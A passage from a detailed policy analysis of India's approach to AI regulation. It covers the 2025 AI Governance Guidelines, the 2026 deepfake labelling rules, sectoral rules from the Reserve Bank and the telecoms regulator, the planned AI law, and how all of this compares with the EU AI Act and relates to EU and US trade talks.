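- safety, resilience and sustainability

Most of these would fit into almost any government's list of AI principles. "Innovation over restraint" is more distinctive because it means officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. Much of the document accordingly covers ways to promote AI, such as subsidised computing, tax rebates and loans for small businesses.

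The committee wanted India to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and to leave this to existing regulators. For example, the Reserve Bank would supervise AI in lending, and the telecoms regulator would supervise AI in phone networks. A new AI Governance Group would coordinate policy. MeitY had asked for mandatory approval twenty months earlier, but the committee advised regulators to avoid requiring approvals or licences unless necessary.

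This arrangement works less well for the job applicant in Pune rejected by hiring software, because hiring has no regulator of its own. The committee's illustrative list of responsible agencies omits the labour ministry. The Guidelines list four existing laws for discrimination by AI recruitment tools. These cover disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have historically faced severe discrimination. If the software marked her down for a surname that suggests her caste, only the last of these laws would be relevant. It is a criminal law aimed mostly at deliberate acts, so it would be hard to apply to a statistical pattern that nobody intended. The committee also relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, whose main duties had not taken effect then and still have not.

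The committee accepted that existing laws have gaps and called for an urgent review. It mentioned the law against determining the sex of a foetus, which India passed to prevent sex-selective abortion, because AI models that analyse medical scans could make sex determination easier. It also suggested a right to data portability, which Parliament had left out of the Act two years earlier.

The committee proposed graded liability, in which a company's responsibility would depend on its role, the level of risk and how careful it had been. If a bank's software wrongly refused a loan, a developer that had tested it and warned the bank of its limits would presumably bear less responsibility than a bank that ignored the warning. The committee did not say how to divide responsibility or who would have to prove carelessness, and it left the details to later amendments. It also noted the Reserve Bank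 committee's advice to tolerate a company's first or one-off failures. That is a reasonable policy for fines, but a customer wrongly refused a loan is harmed as much by a bank's first mistake as by a later one.

The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents to show what harm AI causes in India. Regulators and other authorised bodies could keep local databases that feed into it. Companies could report their failures confidentially and "without the threat of penalties". This could make reports more honest, because companies that expect fines have a reason to hide their mistakes. But reporting would be voluntary, and the companies with the worst failures might still stay silent for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. India already requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours, so the committee could have recommended a similar duty for serious harm from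 AI.

Companies that adopt voluntary safeguards might get government certificates, technical help, venture capital and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under relaxed rules. The committee also hoped that transparency reports, independent audits and scrutiny by competitors would pressure companies.

The committee wrote that regulators might make some of these voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures, and its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks. Its finding that India did not need an AI law was therefore a judgement about conditions in 2025. The government has since promised a consultation paper on AI regulation.

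### How the Guidelines compare with the AI Act

| | AI Act | Indian Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law across the EU | Recommendations; existing Indian laws still apply |
| Risk classes | Banned, high-risk and transparency categories, with few duties for everything else | Six broad types of risk; a classification suited to India to follow |
| Who bears duties | Mainly providers, with fewer duties for deployers | Developers, deployers and users according to their role, with details to follow |
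| Checks before sale | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, usually by the provider | None required; voluntary audits and self-certification |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Voluntary and free of penalties |
| Penalties | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | None of their own |

The practical difference is smaller for now than it appears in the table, because the Act's high-risk duties have not started. But a company selling hiring software in Germany already knows roughly what it will have to do and when.

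Both documents call for safeguards in proportion to risk, human oversight, transparency and fairness. These ideas are too common to show that India took them from Europe. The Guidelines summarise the approaches of 13 jurisdictions. India's is closest to Britain's, in which existing regulators apply a few general principles in their own sectors. Singapore also relies on voluntary frameworks, and its tools for testing AI resemble the Indian government's "techno-legal" approach of building legal requirements into technical systems. India also had its own reasons for choosing this model. Its financial and telecoms regulators were already writing rules on technology, and the seven principles came from a committee of its central bank.

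The definition of an AI system in the Guidelines' glossary matches the OECD's, which the EU also borrowed. The OECD and the Guidelines both put the point that systems vary in "autonomy and adaptiveness" in a separate sentence at the end, while the EU moved it to the beginning. India therefore seems to have copied the OECD directly. The glossary's definitions of bias and explainability match those in an ISO standard that India has adopted.

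The definition of a deepfake, however, is copied word for word from the AI Act. It describes content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The committee had evidently read the Act closely, but it left out the bans, the list of high-risk uses and the assessments. India's Parliament had borrowed from the GDPR in much the same way, but the committee's document is not binding.

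### Should the rules be voluntary?

Amlan Mohanty, a lead author of the Guidelines, defends them by contrasting them with the AI Act. He says in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, a Deutsche Welle report by Krishnan (2025), that Europe imposes strict obligations based on risk, whereas India prefers self-regulation and voluntary measures. In his view, India's approach gives developers more freedom to innovate while they manage the risks responsibly. The committee added that voluntary measures can change quickly and let regulators learn which requirements work before making any binding.

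The delay to Europe's high-risk rules supports the committee's argument. Mohanty's claim about innovation is harder to judge. Yash Shah, who runs a software company, told Deutsche Welle that a financial startup in Bengaluru can deploy an AI model to decide on loans faster than it could under the AI Act. But the Act's credit-scoring rules were not in force when he said this, and they still aren't. Indian lenders already had to follow the Reserve Bank's 2022 digital lending guidelines, which require transparency and accountability in automated decisions. Shah's example may therefore reflect how companies expect the two systems to work more than how they work now.

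Amber Sinha, who had criticised the 2024 advisory, argues in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025) that the Guidelines are vague about accountability and liability. The committee blamed poor enforcement of existing laws, but in Sinha's view it offered little to improve enforcement beyond telling regulators to be vigilant. Sinha thinks the Guidelines mainly allowed the government to present a governance framework at the international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

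Sinha's criticism of the contents is a little unfair, because the proposed incident database and the list of laws for each type of harm would help a regulator that wanted to act. But the liability section supports the criticism, since it lists the relevant factors without weighting them.

Sinha's more serious objection is that the government chose to regulate deepfakes, which worry politicians, while the Guidelines leave out controversial state uses of AI such as face recognition in public services. Mohanty's argument about innovation doesn't apply here, because restricting how public authorities use face recognition would do little to stop a startup from developing new products. The Guidelines do recommend training the police to investigate crimes that involve AI. The omission is not surprising, since India's data protection law also became more lenient towards the state with each draft.

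Other critics told Deutsche Welle that the Guidelines were too narrow or too weak. Urvashi Aneja, who heads the research firm Digital Futures Lab, said they ignored job losses and psychological and environmental harm. She also said they did not discuss market concentration, although the committee briefly mentions it as a source of systemic risk. Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, pointed out that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring the Guidelines, and called for a dedicated AI law.

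### Did companies comply?

The advisories provide some evidence that companies were neglecting even duties that were already binding. MeitY began its letter of 1 March 2024 by complaining that platforms were failing in their due diligence, only two months after reminding them of it. It repeated the complaint on 15 March, according to LatestLY's *Govt Removes Permit Requirement for Untested AI Models, Calls for Labelling Content* (2024). However, the ministry had a reason to exaggerate, because it was justifying further demands.

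The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva says that platforms that followed advisories did so to manage risk, since no rule explicitly made compliance a condition of safe harbour. ThePrint adds that platforms could contest the advisories or delay complying without a clear legal consequence. Both accounts suggest that companies complied because they feared losing their immunity. The Guidelines lack even that threat, so they will probably have less effect on companies that see no benefit in following them.

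In March 2024, MeitY asked platforms to put identifiers on potentially deceptive AI content, and in February 2026 the government made labelling mandatory. This suggests that the government was not satisfied with what platforms had done voluntarily, although political concern about deepfakes could have led to the same rule even if many platforms had complied.

A good test of the Guidelines would separate their effect from other influences on companies. Large American developers already publish safety reports for readers around the world, so a report that also covers India would be little evidence that the Guidelines had an effect. An Indian lender or hiring company with no foreign customers would provide better evidence if it started publishing bias tests or reporting its own failures to the incident database.

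Government bodies have been more willing to follow the Guidelines' approach. In October 2026 the telecoms regulator released draft guidelines on AI that, from the description in Rai's *TRAI & AI* (2026), appear to use the same seven principles. The next month CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines for AI security audits with four levels of risk. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that the requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply equally to startups. But CERT-In did not say what law the guidelines are based on, when they apply or what happens to an organisation that ignores them, so companies face much the same uncertainty as they did with the 2024 advisories.

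The ministry's position has changed since it published the Guidelines. When they came out, its most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". By July 2026 he was calling for "guardrails that AI platforms must follow", according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He cited a growing global belief that AI needs regulation, and noted that even the United States had begun to restrict access to some frontier models. He did not say that Indian companies had ignored the Guidelines. The committee had hoped that experience with voluntary measures would show which rules should become binding, but the government began planning binding rules within a year, apparently because of events abroad.

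## India's binding AI rules and its planned AI law

In February 2026, three months after the Guidelines recommended a voluntary approach, India made labels compulsory for realistic AI-generated media. The government now wants a general AI law, but it has published neither a draft nor the consultation paper that is supposed to come first.

### The labelling rules

MeitY amended the IT Rules on 10 February and gave companies ten days to comply. It had released a draft the previous October, but the final text still shows signs of haste. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued six days after the rules took effect, corrects two passages that cited India's code of criminal procedure and left out its penal code.

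The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government-run portal, defines this as sound, images or video made or altered with a computer so that they appear authentic, if they show a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for real. A realistic fake video of a minister accepting a bribe would count, but a cartoon of the same scene would not.

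The definition is not limited to AI, so it needs exceptions for everyday work. The law firm commentary *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (Freshfields, 2026) lists three exceptions, for routine editing that does not change the meaning, preparing documents such as presentations, and improving accessibility (for example, by translation), but there is none for satire.

Companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must label it prominently. Where feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata or an identifier that traces the content to the tool, and they must not let users remove it. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), they must also use technical measures to stop people from making unlawful content, such as forged documents or sexual images of someone who has not consented. Social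 media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools before publishing, and label any synthetic content.

The October draft would have required the label to fill at least a tenth of the picture, or the first tenth of an audio clip, but MeitY dropped this from the final rules. In April it proposed requiring the label to stay visible "throughout the duration of the content", as quoted by ThePrint. Under that proposal, a notice in only the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough.

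The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content. Platforms now have three hours, instead of 36, to obey a court order or government notice, and two hours, instead of 24, to act on complaints about nudity, impersonation or manipulated images. Two hours leaves little time to find out whether a video is fake. Around one billion Indians are online (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*), so the largest platforms will presumably leave many of these decisions to software.

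Safe harbour gives platforms another reason to remove too much content. According to Vikaspedia, a platform that takes content down under the rules keeps its immunity, even if an automated tool made the decision. A large platform that knowingly leaves unlawful synthetic content online has failed in its due diligence and may lose its immunity. Removing a genuine video therefore carries much less legal risk than keeping a fake one. For example, a minister filmed taking a bribe could falsely complain that the video is a deepfake, and the platform would have two hours to decide whether to remove it.

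### How they compare with Article 50

| | India's IT Rules | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 20 February 2026 | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December for marking by older generators |
| Who has duties | Companies that offer generation tools; large platforms that host the content | Providers of AI systems; professional deployers |
| Hidden marking | Realistic sound, images and video | Synthetic text, sound, images and video, realistic or not |
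| Visible label | Realistic sound, images and video | Deepfakes, with a lighter duty for satire and art; some text on public matters |
| Chatbots must identify themselves | No | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Deadlines for removal | Two or three hours in many cases | None |
| Main sanction | Loss of safe harbour | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

India's rules are stricter than the AI Act for platforms, which the Act mostly leaves to a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act. That law lists marking deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take to reduce risks. India's rules are looser for text, because their definition does not include synthetic text. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for information technology, mentioned such text among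 the dangers of deepfakes in August.

India's rules bind only intermediaries, and an image generator may not count as one, so the rules may also fail to cover some of the companies that make the content. The European duty covers them because it applies to whoever provides the system.

A developer could use the same hidden marking to satisfy both laws. Markings that Indian users find in realistic images are no longer evidence of de facto diffusion, since Indian law now requires them. A researcher would have to look in India for practices that only Europe requires, such as marking AI-written text and cartoons or having chatbots identify themselves as machines.

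The evidence that India borrowed these rules from the EU is mixed. The AI Act's text was public more than a year before India's draft, and its marking duty has an exception for standard editing similar to India's. But India's rules use a different term and definition, even though the Guidelines had copied the AI Act's definition of a deepfake word for word. In its March 2024 advisories, before the AI Act became law, MeitY had also asked platforms to put permanent identifiers on potential deepfakes.

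China's rules are closer to India's than Europe's are. Since September 2025, China has required users to declare synthetic content when they post it, and platforms to check for it and add labels. India's draft, published the following month, has the same three steps. This may be a coincidence, because any government that regulates the internet through its platforms could arrive at them. Europe also requires deepfakes to be labelled, but that overlap alone doesn't show that India followed Europe rather than China.

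### Banks, phone networks and courts

India's financial regulator has also begun to write rules on AI. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the Reserve Bank issued a directive in early June on cyber risks from frontier AI. Banks had until the end of the month to submit a board-approved assessment of the gaps in their defences. On 24 June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing "model risk", which extends to AI systems and to models that banks get from third parties.

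The AI Act also covers banks' use of AI, since it lists credit scoring as high-risk, but it is meant to protect loan applicants. Model risk usually means the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because its model is wrong. A rule to limit this risk helps a wrongly rejected borrower only where her interests and the bank's coincide. The US Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk management in 2011, so the idea did not have to come from Europe.

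The telecoms regulator's draft guidelines of October 2026 propose risk-based policies on AI, approval before use and incident reports. They go further than MeitY's Guidelines, which discouraged approvals and left incident reporting voluntary. All three proposals have counterparts in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing because phone network operators were already used to classifying risks and reporting failures. If each Indian regulator writes its own version of these duties, telecoms and finance may end up with much of what the Act requires for high-risk systems, while hiring has nothing comparable.

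Courts have dealt with other cases under older laws. On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside two company law tribunals' orders because the orders relied on fake precedents generated by AI. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a government minister and his family. A later *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that the court asked why people had to sue before platforms dealt with clearly abusive material. Most victims can't afford to sue, though a film star or a minister usually can.

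The ministry can also delay a product that no rule specifically covers. When WhatsApp announced optional usernames in late June, MeitY worried that fraudsters would use them to impersonate people. It gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79, the safe harbour provision, and asked it not to launch in India until a consultation was over. MeitY could make the same request about a chatbot that it considered an intermediary. In March 2024 it withdrew its demand for prior permission for AI models, but the WhatsApp case suggests that it can still get something similar from individual companies.

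### Paying for training data

India and the EU take nearly opposite approaches to copyrighted work in training data. EU copyright law lets a developer copy work that it can lawfully access, without payment, unless the owner has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence instead. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse, but developers would have to pay royalties from their models' revenue.

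A large newspaper might prefer the European rule, because the rule would let it opt out and then negotiate a price. A small publisher in Odisha has little bargaining power and would probably do better under a compulsory licence, provided that the body distributing the royalties could work out what the publisher was owed. Indian officials have proposed a different solution to a problem the EU had already legislated on.

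The proposal has not advanced much since. The committee promised a second paper within two months of the first but still had not prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, which ANI had sued for using its reports. Nadkarni reports that the court found, at this preliminary stage, that storing the reports for training was fair dealing, which the Copyright Act allows. If that view prevails, developers can already train on Indian journalism for free, and they would have good reason to oppose a compulsory licence that made them pay.

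### From "not needed" to a planned law

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a separate AI law. It preferred to use the Information Technology Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and intellectual property law as far as possible.

On 13 April 2026 MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group, a body of ministers and senior officials that coordinates AI policy. In an earlier *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Nadkarni describes it as India's first formal body of this kind. Vaishnaw chairs it, and its members include the government's chief economic adviser, its principal scientific adviser and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. A separate expert committee, with members from industry associations and universities, advises on technology and policy. Press reports in April suggested the group would seek a unified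 framework for AI.

The group has no members from the Reserve Bank, the telecoms regulator, the competition regulator or the Data Protection Board. The omission is odd because the Guidelines relied mainly on existing regulators. It also makes a general law more likely to overlap with what the Reserve Bank and the telecoms regulator are already drafting.

One of the group's tasks is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". These categories appear to be about how soon India should adopt a technology, whereas the AI Act's risk classes determine what a company must do before it sells a product. The group must also assess how AI affects jobs, so a system that is safe, accurate and legal under the AI Act could still be deferred because it would put too many people out of work.

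Vaishnaw first called for a new law on 11 June. He told the Press Trust of India that AI had made the world very different from 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. On 9 July S. Krishnan announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting. That month he also spoke of learning from both the United States and the EU.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that the paper would be the foundation of India's techno-legal framework for AI. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw argued that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks. The metadata required by the labelling rules is an example of the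 techno-legal approach, since the tool itself does part of what the law requires.

Vaishnaw said that safety was the consultation paper's most important subject. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* also lists deepfakes, psychological risks, skills and inclusive development. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) adds a "human-first approach" and restricting harm. Neither article lists hiring, credit or discrimination, which take up much of the AI Act's high-risk list, though "harm" is broad enough to include them. A law about deepfakes and dangerous models would do little for the job applicant in Pune.

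On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The deadline for the consultation paper passed on 8 November. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in the most advanced models. The article linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

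The explanation is plausible, because a paper planned around deepfakes could look inadequate once models threaten the encryption that protects banks and governments. But the copyright committee is ten months late without that excuse, and the data protection law took six years. The models will also keep changing, so a ministry that waits for them to stop will never publish. Europe, by contrast, was waiting for technical standards, which can be finished.

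If the ministry's statement is sincere, the delay suggests that frontier models have become more central to the planned law. India could then copy the European rules on general-purpose models and ignore the much longer chapter on high-risk uses. It could also follow the United States and restrict access to some frontier models.

### What a draft would have to contain

Without a draft, nobody can compare the planned law's text or structure with the AI Act's. The timing is weak evidence of European influence, since Vaishnaw called for a law in June, just as the EU was finalizing its decision to postpone the high-risk rules. The ministry has since explained its plans by pointing to new models and events in the United States. Krishnan's remark about learning from the EU is the only direct evidence of borrowing, but he also mentioned the United States, and the ministry may study foreign laws and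 still reject them.

The table lists provisions that would help to identify a draft's sources.

| Part of the draft | Would suggest the AI Act | Would suggest another source |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Banned practices and a list of high-risk uses | "Deploy", "pilot" and "defer", or separate classes for each regulator |
| Who has duties | "Providers" and "deployers", with most duties on providers | "Intermediaries" that must show due diligence, as in the IT Rules |
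| Checks before release | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider, using official technical standards | Government permission, as in the March 2024 advisory, or voluntary audits, as in the Guidelines |
| Most capable models | A threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training | A threshold of 10²⁶, as in California, or government control over who gets access |
| Training data | An opt-out for copyright owners | A compulsory licence with royalties |
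| Penalties | Fines based on worldwide turnover | A fixed maximum in rupees, as in the data protection law, or loss of safe harbour |

Some of these would be much better evidence than others. Risk classes alone would prove very little, because CERT-In's guidelines on AI audits already use four levels of risk, and the word "deployer" is weak evidence because the Guidelines already use it. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be strong evidence, because the EU chose that number from many possible ones and an Indian drafter would be unlikely to pick it independently. A list of high-risk uses in the AI Act's order would be strong evidence for the same reason, as would the Act's particular conditions for when a listed use does not count as high-risk.

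A preference for Indian models would depart from the European approach. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to use Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. The AI Act exempts systems used only for defence and otherwise sets the same requirements for European and non-European companies. Favouring Indian models would also make de facto diffusion less likely in those sectors.

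An Indian draft AI law could closely match the wording of the EU's AI Act and still omit its limits on the state, because India's data protection law kept the GDPR's definitions but not most of its limits on the state. If a draft kept the AI Act's restrictions on live face recognition by the police, India would be adopting a part of the European model that its government has so far refused.

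## Trade pressure from the European Union and the United States

The EU and the United States are both pursuing trade agreements with India while India plans its AI law, and either could make access to its own market depend on what that law contains. The EU has asked for almost nothing on AI. The United States wants India to remove digital rules that burden American companies, but India has so far agreed mainly to keep negotiating.

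### The EU–India agreement

India and the EU finished negotiating a free trade agreement on 27 January 2026, almost two decades after they began. Prime Minister Narendra Modi plans to sign it on 16 December, according to Times of Oman's *India-EU FTA 'ready' for Dec 16 signing during PM Modi's Brussels visit* (2026). The European Parliament must then approve it, and it will probably take effect in mid-2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026). Lawyers on both sides can revise the text until the signing.

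The EU did not use the agreement to spread the AI Act's rules to India. The digital trade chapter, which India released as the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), preserves each side's right to regulate and mentions AI only in a footnote to a rule on source code. AI is not among the listed subjects on which the two governments may exchange information, such as spam, electronic signatures and digital government, though they can add subjects by agreement. The EU evidently used its bargaining power on tariffs instead, since India will cut them on 96% of the EU's goods exports, as reported in Hindustan Times' *EU Commission takes crucial step to finalise India-EU free trade deal* (2026).

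Both sides recognise privacy as a fundamental right, but each decides how strictly to protect personal data and when companies may send it abroad. This wording closely follows a clause that the EU has used in trade talks since 2018 to avoid bargaining over the GDPR. Here the clause also leaves India free to have a weaker law.

The chapter lacks two promises that New Zealand made to the EU: not to force companies to keep data in the country, and not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. India agreed only to reconsider data flows within five years of the agreement taking effect. *India-EU Free Trade Agreement*, an analysis by the New Delhi think tank CSEP, finds the chapter notable mainly for what it "carefully avoids".

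India's trade agreement with Britain, in force since July, gives it another reason to be cautious about accepting EU rules on data flows and data localisation. Once India accepts such rules from another trade partner, Britain can negotiate similar ones, according to the UK government's *UK-India CETA chapter 12 digital trade*. If India agreed to them with the EU, Britain would probably ask for them too.

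The EU and India discuss AI in their Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and officials that first met in 2023. At its second meeting, in February 2025, the EU's AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, agreed to share information on research into trustworthy AI. They also planned to work together on large language models and tools for responsible AI. None of this obliges India to regulate AI, but it gives the officials who supervise the AI Act a regular chance to talk to Indian officials. Any influence they have on later drafts of Indian rules will be hard to trace.

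### Source code and audits

The rule on source code is the part of the trade agreement most likely to affect an Indian AI law. Neither India nor the EU may make the other's companies hand over their source code, or give access to it, as a condition of selling software in its market. Regulators, courts and official assessment bodies can still require the code for an inspection, investigation or enforcement action if they are enforcing a law with a legitimate public purpose. The footnote gives "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as an example of such a purpose.

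The main exception covers inspection and examination as well as investigation, and it lets a regulator demand the code as a condition of sale, without waiting for a complaint or an accident. The EU needed such an exception itself, because the AI Act lets authorities demand a high-risk system's source code when tests and audits are not enough. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) seems too pessimistic about the text when it argues that these exceptions are narrow and mostly reactive, and may leave Indian regulators unable to audit algorithms proactively.

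Kushe's worry is more justified under current Indian law. If German software had rejected the job applicant in Pune, an official who wanted the code would first have to find an Indian law that the software might have broken, and an advisory would hardly count as one. An AI law could fill this gap and also require the vendor to run the software on pairs of applications that differ only in the surname. This test would reveal caste bias more directly than reading the code, and the trade agreement does not restrict it.

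### Adequacy as a lever

The EU has more to offer India on data than on AI. To grant an adequacy decision, the European Commission would have to find India's data protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, a test the EU's Court of Justice set in 2015. India asked for similar recognition during the first round of trade talks, which stalled in 2013, but did not get it.

India's DPDP Act would probably fail the EU's adequacy test because its regulator depends on the government, its exemptions for state agencies are wide, and it barely limits sending data on to other countries. The Act's main duties are not yet in force, so the Commission also has no enforcement to examine.

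A less obvious obstacle is that the Act barely covers most of the European data that Indian companies handle. When a company in India processes the data of people abroad under a contract with a foreign client, section 17 exempts it from nearly every duty except keeping the data secure. If a Bengaluru firm ranks a German job applicant's CV for her prospective employer, the Act gives her no right to see or correct her data, and she would have to rely on the GDPR and the employer. The exemption spares exporters a second set of rules, but it also means India could strengthen the rest of the Act without better protecting the data the Commission cares about.

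India could qualify for EU approval to receive personal data without changing the law for its own citizens. It could add rules that cover only European data, as Japan did, or seek approval for a single sector such as outsourcing, which the GDPR allows. India would then protect Europeans' data better than Indians' data, and Indians would gain nothing. Stricter rules for companies would not be enough, however, if Indian agencies could still obtain the data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

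An adequacy decision would mainly save paperwork. Indian companies currently receive European data under standard contractual clauses, in which they promise GDPR-style protection. Their European clients must also assess whether Indian authorities could override those promises. Adequacy would remove the need for both the clauses and the assessment. Small suppliers would benefit most, because large ones already have lawyers and templates.

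India's software exports have grown without it. Exports to Europe rose 14.3% in 2024–25, against 4.9% for the United States, according to the Reserve Bank of India. The following year the total reached $221.4 billion, excluding sales through subsidiaries abroad. The table applies the Reserve Bank's percentages, as given in Prokerala's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026), to that total.

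| Destination, 2025–26 | Share of software exports | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.1% | $120 billion |
| United Kingdom | 15.4% | $34 billion |
| Rest of Europe | 16.4% | $36 billion |
| Elsewhere | 14.1% | $31 billion |

The rest of Europe includes non-EU countries such as Switzerland, so the EU buys at most about a sixth of India's software exports. If adequacy raised those sales by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, exporters would earn about $1.8 billion more a year, which is worth having. But the software industry would get the money, while the security agencies would have to give up some of their freedom, and they have so far benefited from each redraft of the law.

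### What exporters bring home

European clients can influence Indian firms more directly than the trade agreement does. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers that specifies the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply.

Suppose a Stuttgart company sells hiring software under its own name and pays a Bengaluru firm to prepare the training data and build the part that ranks CVs. The Stuttgart company is the provider and answers to the German authorities. To write its technical documentation, it must know where the data came from and how the Bengaluru firm tested for bias. The contract will probably require the firm to keep these records, report faults, announce changes and allow audits. It may also make the firm pay if its mistakes lead to a fine. If the firm hires a company in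 Coimbatore to label the CVs, it will need similar promises from that company, which may never have dealt with a European client. The provider's legal duties do not start until December 2027, but a contract that runs for several years may well include these terms sooner.

De facto diffusion begins only if the Bengaluru firm works the same way for Indian clients. It will probably keep records of its training data for all clients, because engineers who have learned to do this have little reason to stop. Audits and promises of compensation cost money for each client, so an employer in Pune will get them only if it pays. Large exporters can also offer all their clients an international certificate instead of European compliance. Infosys, one of the biggest, obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024.

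Indian exporters do not appear to have campaigned for an Indian law that matches the AI Act. On data protection, they wanted fewer Indian rules to apply to them. When India issued privacy rules in April 2011, outsourcing companies feared that they would have to get consent from their clients' customers abroad. The government exempted them that August, and section 17 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 continues that policy.

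Indian exporters have less reason to lobby for a European-style AI law than the theory of corporate lobbying suggests. An exporter in Bengaluru competes for German contracts with firms in Poland or the Philippines, which an Indian law would not cover. Such a law would add to the exporter's paperwork and mainly burden companies that sell only in India.

Exporters might feel differently if the EU accepted Indian assessments. The AI Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, but the digital chapter does not provide for this. Exporters of hiring software would benefit little, because providers assess it themselves, while exporters of medical devices would benefit more.

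### American pressure on digital rules

India's clearest concession to the United States was ending two digital taxes. From 2016 it charged a 6% levy on payments to foreign companies for online advertising, and from 2020 it charged foreign e-commerce companies 2% of their sales to Indians. In 2021 the US Trade Representative found that the 2% levy discriminated against American companies and prepared tariffs on Indian goods. India ended that levy in August 2024 and the 6% levy on 1 April 2025. On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, including India.

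The Trump administration objects to foreign regulation as well as taxes. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against governments whose taxes, fines or rules target American technology companies. That month Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's digital laws at an AI summit in Paris that Modi co-chaired. In August Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports if countries kept such taxes and rules.

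India accepted some of this language a few months later. The *United States-India Joint Statement* (Ministry of Commerce & Industry, 2026), issued on 7 February, commits the two governments to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade and to work towards digital trade rules in a later, full agreement. Three days later, India issued its labelling rules, which bind the large American platforms, so the promise evidently did not stop India from regulating them.

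The White House's original fact sheet described a firmer commitment. The Week's *From ‘certain pulses’ to ‘digital services tax’* (2026) quotes it as saying that India "will remove its digital services taxes" and negotiate a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The White House's revised *Fact Sheet* (2026) omits both promises and keeps only India's commitment to negotiate digital rules. India had already abolished both of its digital services taxes, so the omission of that promise means little. The omission of the promise on customs duties is more interesting because the EU did not get that promise either. Surabhi's *India-US trade deal* (2026) reports that a senior Indian official told Business Today that digital trade was not part of the interim deal.

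In the joint statement, India promised to decide within six months of the interim agreement taking effect whether to accept American or international standards and tests for American exports in certain sectors. The promise does not mention AI, but if those sectors include products that contain AI, American test results could be enough to sell them in India before Europe has finished its own standards.

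But the two governments have not concluded even the interim agreement. The Week's *The last mile home* (2026) reported that in June they were still discussing digital taxes, data localisation and platform regulation. By July, India had pulled back from the deal. The Atlantic Council's *What it will take for the US and India to conclude* (2026) attributes the repeated failures to tariffs and market access.

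In November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 25% on Indian goods, which would fall to 17% if India signed a trade agreement. *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks* (Dey, 2026) lists the American complaints, which include manufacturing subsidies, directed bank lending and weak enforcement of labour law. Digital rules are not prominent among them, but American negotiators could still require digital concessions in exchange for the lower rate. The negotiators visited India from 30 November to 2 December and left without a deal, according to The New Indian Express' *India, US hold positive discussions on trade pact amid fresh tariff concerns* (2026).

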